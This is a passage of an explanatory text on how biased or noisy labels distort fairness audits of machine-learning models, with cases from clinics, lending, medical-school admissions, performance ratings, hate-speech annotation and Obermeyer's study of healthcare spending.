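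Wang, Liu and Levy reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020). They warn that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on noisy labels and violate it on clean ones. But they also prove that if the labelling errors occur at the same rates in all groups, a model with equal odds on the record has equal true positive rates in fact. The difference lies in the assumption. They suppose that, among people of the same group with the same recorded label, the prediction is unrelated to the truth. The true rates are then mixtures of the recorded ones:

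T = r × (recorded true positive rate) + (1 − r) × (recorded false positive rate)

F = w × (recorded true positive rate) + (1 − w) × (recorded false positive rate)

If r, w and both recorded rates are equal across groups, T and F must be equal too. Wang, Liu and Levy justify the assumption by noting that a model trained only on noisy labels gets all its information about the truth from those labels.

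Anchlia and Choi (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, object that the features also carry information about the truth. In the clinic, the assumption would mean that the tool picks undiagnosed sick women no more often than healthy women. That is plausible if the tool reads only the notes doctors made while reaching their diagnosis. If it reads blood tests or the patient's own account of her symptoms, an undiagnosed sick woman will usually look more like other sick women than like healthy ones, whatever labels the tool learned from. Conversely, the mixture formulas fit best when the error had a cause unrelated to the patient's condition, such as a lost file.

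Many real errors fit neither assumption. Doctors may diagnose severe cases and miss mild ones, and severe cases are also easier for the tool to detect. If the tool picks 90% of the diagnosed women and 70% of those whose cases were missed, its true positive rate for women is still 80%, but the audit measures 90%, higher than the men's 80%. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2020) computes bounds for errors that depend on the features.

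Anchlia and Choi construct a small example with 100 people in each of two groups and a classifier that marks everyone who has a certain feature. It marks 30 of the 40 true positives in both groups, so the true positive rates are equal at 75%. Against the recorded labels, it marks 35 of 55 positives in one group (64%) and 20 of 40 in the other (50%). The mixture formula predicts 73% and 60%, which is too high because the label errors depend on the feature. In one group, half of the true negatives without the feature have a positive label, compared with an eighth of those with it.

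Biased labels can also make an unfair model look fairer than it is. In the same work, Anchlia and Choi generated three artificial datasets with both true and biased labels and tested four models on each, two of them trained with methods meant to improve fairness. In all 12 cases, the average gap in true positive rates was smaller when measured on the biased labels than on the true ones. For a model trained on the true labels of the smallest dataset, the gap was 20 points on the true labels but 4 points on the biased ones.

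### Calibration

Calibration fails in a simpler way. If q is the true risk of people with a given score, their recorded risk is

rq + w(1 − q)

as long as the doctors' error rates do not vary with the score. In the clinic where doctors diagnose all the sick men, half of the sick women and no healthy people, the recorded risk is q for men and q/2 for women. A score of 0.3 that is calibrated on the record therefore stands for a true risk of 30% in a man and 60% in a woman.

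A clinic that scanned everyone with a score above 0.4 would scan men whose risk exceeds 40% and women whose risk exceeds 80%. With a threshold above 0.5, it would scan no women at all, because a woman who certainly has the disease still has only a 50% chance of being diagnosed. The auditor would find this score well calibrated but would object to one that gave the true risk, since only 30% of the women with a score of 0.6 would have a diagnosis.

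Label errors distort the share of selected patients who are sick in the same way. The original tool selects 440 men and 440 women, and 320 of each group, or 73%, are sick. In the recorded data, the figure stays at 73% for men but drops to 36% for women, so the tool seems half as reliable for women. Measured against true illness, the tool has equal error rates and equal predictive values for both groups, but the recorded base rates of 40% and 20% create the conflict between these two criteria that Chouldechova described.

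Ordinary training produces roughly this kind of score when the model can infer a patient's sex from the features. When it can't, it gives men and women with the same symptoms the same score. With equal numbers of men and women, that score is the average of q and q/2, or three quarters of the true risk, so a score of 0.3 corresponds to a true risk of 40% in both groups. The model underestimates everyone's risk equally, but it fails a calibration test on recorded diagnoses because 40% of the men with this score have a diagnosis and only 20% of the women do. The biased labels harm women less here than in the first model, even though this model does worse in the audit.

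### Demographic parity

Demographic parity compares selection rates, so wrong labels cannot distort the measurement. The original tool selects 44% of men and 44% of women, regardless of what the doctors recorded. Label errors can still affect whom the tool selects, because its model learned from the labels.

Demographic parity gives women an equal share of the scans, but it doesn't direct those scans to the women who need them. Suppose the clinic adopts the copy of the record, which picks 400 men and 200 women, and then adds 200 women at random from the other 800 to equalize the numbers. About 50 of the added women will be hidden positives. The clinic now scans 40% of each group and finds all 400 sick men but only about 250 of the 400 sick women. The other women it scans, about 150, are healthy.

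### Which constraints survive which errors

So far the clinic has mostly worked with a finished tool. An organization may instead train a model under a fairness constraint and hope that a model that satisfies the constraint on biased labels also satisfies it on the true labels. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2023) worked out when this happens.

In one model, a lender sees a single number for each applicant, such as a credit score, and sets a threshold for each group. The lender gains from borrowers who repay, loses from those who default, and picks the most profitable thresholds that satisfy the fairness constraint on the recorded data. In one version, earlier decision makers have marked some qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified. In the other, they have marked some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified. In both versions, the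 chance of a wrong label is unrelated to the applicant's score.

Under that condition, the results follow from the mixture formulas. When the only errors are hidden positives in the disadvantaged group, every positive label is correct. The recorded true positive rate is therefore correct at every threshold, and thresholds that equalize the recorded rates across groups also equalize the actual rates. The recorded false positive rate is wrong because it counts the hidden positives as negatives, so equalizing it across groups does not equalize the actual rates. When the only errors are incorrect positive labels in the advantaged group, a constraint on false positive rates still works, but one on true positive rates does not. Neither kind of error affects demographic parity. Equalized odds constrains both rates, so either kind of error can break it.

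A fairness constraint can still hold when labels are wrong and yet lead to bad decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when qualified members of the disadvantaged group are recorded as unqualified, the thresholds for both groups rise. Under demographic parity, for example, the lender sets the two thresholds so that the average chance of repayment at the threshold, weighted by group size, equals the break-even chance. The label errors lower the apparent chance of repayment in the disadvantaged group and therefore the average. Because selection rates must stay equal, the lender can restore the average only by raising both thresholds. The lender then refuses good borrowers in both groups and earns less. When few members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, a small amount of label bias moves that group's threshold more under demographic parity than under equal true positive rates.

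Liao and Naghizadeh tested how label errors affect fairness constraints, using the credit scores from Hardt and colleagues for black and white borrowers. They treated the repayment rates in the data (34% for black and 76% for white borrowers) as the truth, lowered the recorded chance of repayment for black borrowers, and applied the thresholds chosen on the altered data to the original data. The constraints on selection rates and true positive rates still held. Under the constraint on false positive rates, the gap in those rates between the two groups grew from less than 1 percentage point to 4. Equalized odds held fairly well, which Liao and Naghizadeh attribute to peculiarities of this dataset.

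Without a fairness constraint, the lender stopped lending to black borrowers even at fairly low levels of bias. A default was assumed to cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, so the lender approved only applicants whose chance of repaying appeared to be at least 10/11, or about 91%. Once more than 9% of black repayers at every score are recorded as defaulters, even an applicant who is certain to repay appears to fall below that threshold. All the fairness constraints prevented this exclusion, including the one on false positive rates, although it no longer held for true outcomes. At high levels of bias, the lender earned more under that constraint than without any.

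Two further experiments used models with many features. The Adult dataset contains American census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The German dataset contains loan applicants classed as good or bad credit risks, whom Liao and Naghizadeh split into two groups at age 30. They flipped a growing share of the training labels, trained a model under each constraint, and measured the remaining gap on unflipped labels. The table gives the slope of that gap, where 0.5 means that the gap widens by 5 points for every further 10% of labels flipped.

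| Constraint | Adult, women's positives flipped | Adult, men's negatives flipped | German, younger applicants' positives flipped | German, older applicants' negatives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

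Most of the slopes fit the theory, but their sizes vary greatly, largely because of differences in base rates. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. If a fifth of the women's positives are flipped to negatives, they make up only 2.5% of the women's recorded negatives, so the false positive rate barely changes. If a fifth of the men's negatives are flipped to positives, they make up 31% of the men's recorded positives. An auditor who knows roughly how common each kind of error is can use the formulas for π and ρ to determine which matters more.

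The German data are an exception. Flipping the older applicants' negative labels should have broken the constraint on true positive rates, but the slope is only 0.007. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that few older applicants are bad risks, so there were few labels to flip, and that the true positive rates were already close to their maximum, at 92% and 85%. The slope of 0.166 for equalized odds in the same column is harder to explain, because neither half of the criterion changed much when imposed on its own.

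These results depend on label flips that are unrelated to the features. If loan officers misjudged only repayers with short credit histories, the recorded repayers would no longer be a representative sample of all repayers, and a constraint on true positive rates could fail as well. Errors in the features can break demographic parity too. If one group's recorded scores are too low, a lender who equalizes selection rates on those scores will not have equalized them on the correct ones. Liao and Naghizadeh also had to treat the existing labels as true, although they suspect that such datasets are already biased. They argue that some of the findings would still hold if the existing errors are of the kind they added.

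### Training on biased labels without a constraint

Ceccon and colleagues measured how biased labels affect models with no fairness constraint, using seven datasets, two of them collections of medical images. In the training data, they relabelled 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. They kept the original labels in the test data, so the measured gaps between groups are real to the extent that those labels are correct.

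The table gives the difference in true positive rates between the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs. The models are logistic regressions for the tabular data and neural networks for the images. None of them had group membership as an input. The last column shows how well a separate model predicted the group from the remaining features, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

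| Dataset and groups | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Group guessable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult: married, unmarried | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Crime: white, other | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays: men, women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images: lighter, darker skin | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
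| German credit: older, younger | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS: white, Black | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Employment: white, other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels produced a statistically significant increase in four of the eight comparisons, and flipping all of them did so in six. The increases were largest where the features reveal a person's group. With all labels flipped in the Adult data, the true positive rate for women fell from 53% to 5%, while the rate for men stayed at about 60%. The model had learned to identify women from their other characteristics and predict low incomes for them.

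When the features reveal little about a person's group, flipped labels worsen predictions for everyone, as with the clinic's model that could not tell men from women. In the employment data, flipping all the labels lowered the true positive rate from 83% to 75% in the advantaged group and from 79% to 66% in the disadvantaged group. To test this explanation, Ceccon and colleagues took the Adult and employment data and removed, one at a time, the features most closely correlated with the group. The flipped labels then had less effect on the gap, especially in the Adult data, where the features had revealed the most about the group.

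A model's gap can shrink because the model has become useless, as happened in an experiment on the COMPAS data, where a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend. Ceccon and colleagues changed all the positive labels of Black defendants to negative and trained a support vector classifier, another common type of model. Its gap fell from 18 points to zero because it predicted that every defendant would reoffend. The true positive rate was therefore zero for both groups, and the model satisfied equal opportunity and demographic parity perfectly.

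Label errors usually changed selection rates less than they changed true positive rates. In the X-ray data, flipping all the women's positive labels opened a gap of 48 points in true positive rates but only 10 points in selection rates. An auditor who relied on demographic parity because it needs no labels would have seen only the 10-point gap.

Ceccon and colleagues also compared biased labels with the more familiar problem of having too few members of a group in the training data. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, and by less than flipped labels did. In six of the eight, the average gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was included with a fifth of its positive labels flipped. Most of these differences are well within the variation between runs. The clearest difference was by marital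 status, where leaving out unmarried people narrowed the gap by 13 points. Collecting data on a group can thus be worse than collecting none if the labels are bad enough, though these experiments do not show how bad they must be.

An organization without clean test labels could not have calculated any of these figures. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs only the recorded data. They measure how well a model ranks recorded positives above recorded negatives, both within each group and between groups, and compare the results. Positives wrongly recorded as negatives tend to get high scores, which makes the ranking look worse for their group. The measure rose with the share of flipped labels in nearly all the datasets, although it hardly moved for COMPAS. It also rises when the labels are right but the features are less informative about one group, so the clinic's auditor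 would get the same warning whether the doctors had missed 200 sick women or the tool really was worse at recognizing healthy women.

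## Labels made by human judgement

The clinic's labels were wrong because doctors overlooked sick women. Many other labels record one person's judgement of another, or of something another person wrote. Organizations train models on their own past decisions, on ratings of people's work, and on the answers of hired annotators, and prejudice can bias any of these labels. The evidence that it does is strong in some cases and contested in others.

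### Past decisions: St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's in London, wrote a computer program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview. The school also hoped that the program would make selection more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, describe how he analysed his colleagues' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

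The true outcome here is suitability for medical training, and the recorded label is the panel's grading. The panel had marked down women and people from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls discovering this in November 1986, when he was a lecturer at the school and passed an office where an administrator was running the program. At his request, the administrator entered the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score went from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant a rejection. The administrator had raised concerns two years earlier, and his manager had told him to keep them confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had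 seen nothing wrong.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, so it may have refused up to roughly one interview on these grounds for every eight it held. The commission criticized staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew but failed to report it. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

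These applicants were hidden positives, meaning suitable people whom the panel had graded as unsuitable. Any criterion that uses the gradings as the outcome, including equalized odds and calibration by group, would have hidden the problem because the program nearly copied the gradings. Demographic parity would have shown a gap in interview rates, but nobody had a record of the applicants' race. The commission recommended adding a question about race to the form. The only available comparison was between students already admitted, and it made St George's look better because about 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

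Collier's test needed no outcomes. He changed only the applicant's group and checked whether the score changed. This worked because the program used sex and race directly. A model trained on the same gradings without those two fields would have given both versions of the applicant the same score, while still giving people lower scores for being born abroad.

Withdrawing a program does not correct the decisions it copied. The Independent later reported two surveys of admissions to British medical schools. One found that white students were up to five times as likely to get a place as minority students with similar school grades, and the other found that white applicants were about one and a half times as likely to be accepted. Schools assess more than grades, so neither figure measures prejudice exactly. But a program trained on those decisions would have learned whatever caused the gap.

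### Supervisors' ratings

The insurer in the earlier example counts an employee as good if her managers' reviews average 4 or more. Researchers can't observe how a manager would have rated the same person as a member of another group, so they compare group averages. They express the gap as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

*A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) combined 97 studies covering about 110,000 employees. White employees' ratings averaged 0.28 standard deviations higher than Black employees' ratings (d = 0.28). If a firm has this gap and ratings in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a cutoff that labels half of its white employees as good will label 39% of its Black employees as good.

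To see how much of this comes from the raters, McKay and McDaniel looked at measures that involve no opinion, such as attendance records and test scores. The gap on those measures was 0.22, which would change the 39% to 41%. That suggests prejudice plays a small role, but comparisons within one kind of performance give mixed results. For work samples scored on a single item, the gap was 0.52 when people judged the work and 0.39 when the scoring was mechanical. For absence, it was −0.01 when supervisors rated attendance and 0.11 in the attendance records. Some of these figures come from only a handful of samples.

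Other reviews of the same question disagree. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found gaps on objective measures as large as those in ratings, or somewhat larger. *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, which compared white with non-white employees, found a gap of 0.284 in supervisors' ratings and none in objective results (−0.009).

One reason for the conflict may be that the gap depends heavily on what is measured. In McKay and McDaniel's data it was 0.53 on tests of job knowledge but only 0.07 on personality and social skills, so each review's result depends on its mix of measures. They discuss differences in cognitive test scores, biased raters and unequal opportunities as possible causes, but call this discussion "largely speculative". Objective records can also be unfair. McKay and McDaniel did not exclude studies in which Black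 and white police officers worked in sectors with different crime rates. In such studies, an officer's figures depend partly on where the officer was posted.

There is better evidence that ratings depend on who gives them. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, found that white and Black raters each gave higher ratings to employees of their own race, by similar amounts. If the two groups were judging comparable employees, at least one group was wrong. The pattern is less regular in ratings of managers. In *Rater-Ratee Race Effects in Developmental Performance Ratings of Managers*, white bosses favoured white managers but white subordinates did not. Black raters rated managers of both races higher than white raters did.

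Mracek (2011), in *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, used hands-on performance tests as a stand-in for the true outcome. Compared with the test results, supervisors and peers both rated minority workers too highly, and supervisors from the majority group did not mark them down. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* pooled 25 studies and found that ratings followed measured performance more closely for Black than for white employees. The ratings may therefore be noisier labels for white employees, in which case an audit would tend to understate how well a model identifies good work among them.

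Customer ratings provide the clearest sign of prejudice. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (2025) studied a home-services platform that replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or down. Under the five-star scale, non-white workers received lower ratings and earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned for the same work. The new scale eliminated the discrimination, which would be hard to explain if the old gap had reflected the quality of the work. Murray, in a summary for Rice University's business school, reports that 85% of customers already gave five stars, so a worker's standing depended on how often satisfied customers gave four.

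If a firm used "five stars" as its label for good work, the label would miss some good work by non-white workers. Supervisors' ratings may contain missed positives in one group, false positives in another, or both, and it is not settled which. In any of these cases, a model that learned the raters' preferences could satisfy equalized odds on the ratings. A check for demographic parity would reveal the gap between groups, but not whether it came from the raters, the postings or the work.

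### Annotators and dialect

Social media companies train classifiers to find offensive posts, using labels from people who read each post and usually know nothing about its author. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used sets of tweets. In one, at least three paid annotators marked each of 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the other, five annotators marked each of 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A separate model used the words in each tweet to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

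A correlation does not prove the annotators wrong. The first set's creators found their tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, which could have brought in an unrepresentative sample of tweets in the dialect. But classifiers trained on these labels made very different mistakes in the two dialects:

| Measured against the annotators' labels | African American English | White-aligned English |
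|---|---|---|
| First set: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First set: wrongly marked offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First set: wrongly marked "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second set: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Second set: wrongly marked abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second set: wrongly marked "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

An auditor who compared only accuracy would have thought that the first classifier worked better for African American English. The false positive rates show the problem, but they probably understate it because they are computed from the same suspect labels. Suppose that annotators wrongly label 20 of 100 harmless tweets as offensive. The classifier, having learned from such mistakes, flags 18 of those 20 and 37 of the other 80. The auditor would calculate a false positive rate of 46% (37 of 80), while the true rate is 55% (55 of 100). A classifier that reproduced every label exactly, like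 the copy of the clinic's diagnoses, would satisfy equalized odds and still flag the 20 harmless tweets.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets that had no labels. On average, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned English. In a third collection, where users had stated their race, the figures were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. This comparison tests demographic parity. It avoids the biased labels, but it requires the assumption, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same bias in all of them.

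To test whether the annotators were the cause, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. In each of three conditions, a different group of workers provided five new annotations per tweet. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers in the first group judged the tweet offensive to anyone in 42.5% of answers, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Workers judged the tweet offensive to themselves in 26.9% of answers in the first group and 18.0% in the third. The smaller drop in the second group was not statistically significant.

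The tweets had the same wording in all three conditions, so the original labels depended partly on what annotators did not know or did not consider. The experiment does not show which answers were right. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back from flagging tweets so as not to seem prejudiced, which would replace false positives with false negatives. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that prompts like those in the experiment can also strengthen annotators' biases instead of reducing them.

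### Who the annotators are

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that people unfamiliar with African American English more often label it as racist, and that such people are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. If this unfamiliarity causes the labeling errors, a company might hire annotators who know the dialect. Paying for experts may not help, because the paper also cites a finding that experts and crowd workers show similar biases.

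Recruiting annotators by race is not enough either. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing, with no overlap. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

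Beliefs mattered more, especially for the anti-Black posts. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated those posts (correlation −0.57). People with higher scores also rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist (correlation 0.09). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. If a pool had many such annotators, they would miss posts that attack Black people and wrongly flag posts that Black people write.

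These errors may carry over into products. *Annotators with Attitudes* tested Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company that was trained on crowdsourced labels. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings given by people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance.

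### Disagreement between annotators

Dataset builders usually settle disagreements by averaging or by majority vote, which works well if the disagreements are random mistakes about a fact. When five annotators each have a 20% chance of error, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of misreading a certain kind of harmless joke, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. Voting removes individual slips but makes shared misreadings more common, and the final label doesn't record who disagreed.

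Sometimes a label has no single correct answer. In the 2019 experiment, workers who saw only the tweet called 26.9% of the tweets in African American English offensive to themselves and 42.5% offensive to anyone. Both answers can be accurate, so workers who are asked only whether a tweet "is offensive" have to guess which question to answer. *Annotators with Attitudes* notes that large disagreements persist even with detailed definitions, and that some datasets built with such definitions are still biased against African American English.

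Some labels are still better than others. One of the anti-Black posts says that the writer does not like Black doctors, and one of the posts in African American English wishes a friend well. Someone who finds nothing racist in the first, or finds the second offensive, has made a mistake that a platform has no reason to preserve. Disagreement about swearing, however, is a dispute over a definition, like the quarrel between the insurer's directors. One of the five posts with swearing complains that mosquito bites hurt. On average, people with more traditional values rated these five posts as more offensive than other people did, and no further study of the posts would prove either side wrong.

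A platform that trains a classifier has to adopt some answer because, as Jacobs observes, something is implemented even without an agreed definition. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends recording who the annotators were and what they believe, and modelling the spread of their answers instead of a single label. An auditor with such records could compute each group's false positive rate separately for each set of annotators. If tweets in African American English have a higher false positive rate whichever annotators supply the labels, the dispute over definitions does not affect the finding. If the rate is higher only by some annotators' standards, the auditor cannot say whether the classifier satisfies equalized odds until the platform decides whose judgement counts.

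### Outlines drawn on images

Labels can depend on judgement even when they look technical. In medical image segmentation, a person outlines a tumour or a skin lesion, and a model learns to draw similar outlines. An outline that is too small turns the pixels it wrongly leaves out into false negatives, and one that is too large creates false positives. In its experiment on celebrity faces, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's.

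Their audit looks for bias using only the recorded outlines. It divides the images into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object. The audit counts a pixel as a suspected error when the model predicts the opposite label with at least the average probability it gives that label across the pixels that carry it. It divides the number of suspected errors by the area that either the label or the model assigns to the object, averages the result within each group, and records whether the outlines tend to be too small or too large.

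The suspected error rate for men stayed near 3% throughout. For women it was 3.1% when no outlines were shrunk, 9.3% when a quarter were and 15.0% when half were, and the audit correctly identified the direction of the error. When all the women's outlines were too small, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw them that way, so its outlines differed less from the recorded ones.

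In a collection of 2,394 real skin images with two to five outlines each, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. Annotators may have drawn lesions on darker skin too small, or those images may be harder for the model. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Overlap scores computed against the recorded outlines can exaggerate a gap as well as hide one. When half of the women's outlines were too large, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7. Equalized odds also failed as a safeguard. When half of the outlines were shrunken, the true gap was 5.7 points with a training penalty for unequal error rates on the recorded pixels and 5.5 points without it.

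### Labels written by language models

A company can also have a language model write or revise its labels. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes an early example, in which Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to correct labels for dialect. They gave it a few examples and had it translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. The accuracy of the corrected label therefore depends on the translation. Dropping an insult produces a false negative, and making a friendly greeting sound hostile produces a false positive.

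When a language model assigns the labels directly, its errors can be harder to notice than those of a crowd. People who misread a dialect to different degrees will sometimes disagree, which gives the company a reason to recheck the labels, but repeated runs of one model may agree because they all misread the dialect in the same way. If the company also uses that model to label its test data, a classifier that reproduces the misreading will pass equalized odds.

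A version of Collier's test can reveal such a difference without any trusted labels. Sap and colleagues (2019) used one to test Perspective, with pairs of phrases that mean the same thing in two dialects. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave 95% to an equivalent African American English phrase containing the word "ass". The same pairs would show whether a language model labels the two dialects differently, as long as speakers of both agree that the phrases are equivalent.

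## Medical spending used as the label for medical need

Medical spending can be a biased label when a hospital uses it to represent how much care patients need, as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed. This is true even though insurers know to the dollar what they paid for each patient's care, and the figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the patient, as a manager's rating or an annotator's label does. The researchers had access to data that outside auditors rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict, and separate records of the patients' health.

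### The program and the score

Many American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who gets them. Ideally, health systems would pick the patients who would benefit most. They assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, so choosing patients becomes a matter of predicting need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

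Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. It used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the program and referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

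The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured, with a total of about 100,000 patient-years (one patient observed for one year). The true outcome Y* is a patient's need for care, and the recorded label Y is spending. To measure need separately, Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the hospital's health records and looked at blood pressure and laboratory results.

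### Two audits of the same score

When checked against spending, the score was close to calibrated for both groups, and the small gaps would not have worried many auditors. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

A check for demographic parity would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm automatically selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. An auditor who expected equal selection rates would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

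But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. A gap remained between patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

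The two audits disagree because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Insured patients can still face barriers to care, such as transport, time off work and childcare. Trust may matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

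As with the clinic's missed diagnoses, calibration on the biased record hid the problem, and predicting spending more accurately would not have helped.

### The number of patients affected

To measure the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program with no health gap between Black and White patients at the threshold. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulated program would automatically select about 12% of the Black patients and 2% of the White patients in this sample.

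This figure measures the gap but does not forecast what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps use the patients' actual illness counts for the year, which no algorithm would know in advance. The swaps also never replace a healthy White patient with a sicker White patient.

A more realistic figure comes from three new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third. Each model was trained on a different label, and none used race as an input. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

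| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but each model was still fairly good at finding patients with high values of the other two outcomes. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of label mattered so much.

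Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. The hospital enrolled patients in 1.3% of the patient-years, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness from the same score ranges would have made it 26.9%. The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, whereas an equally large group chosen by predicted illness alone would have had 7.6%. Not all of this difference is due to the doctors' judgement, because practice location and other administrative factors also affected enrolment.

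### The manufacturer and the industry

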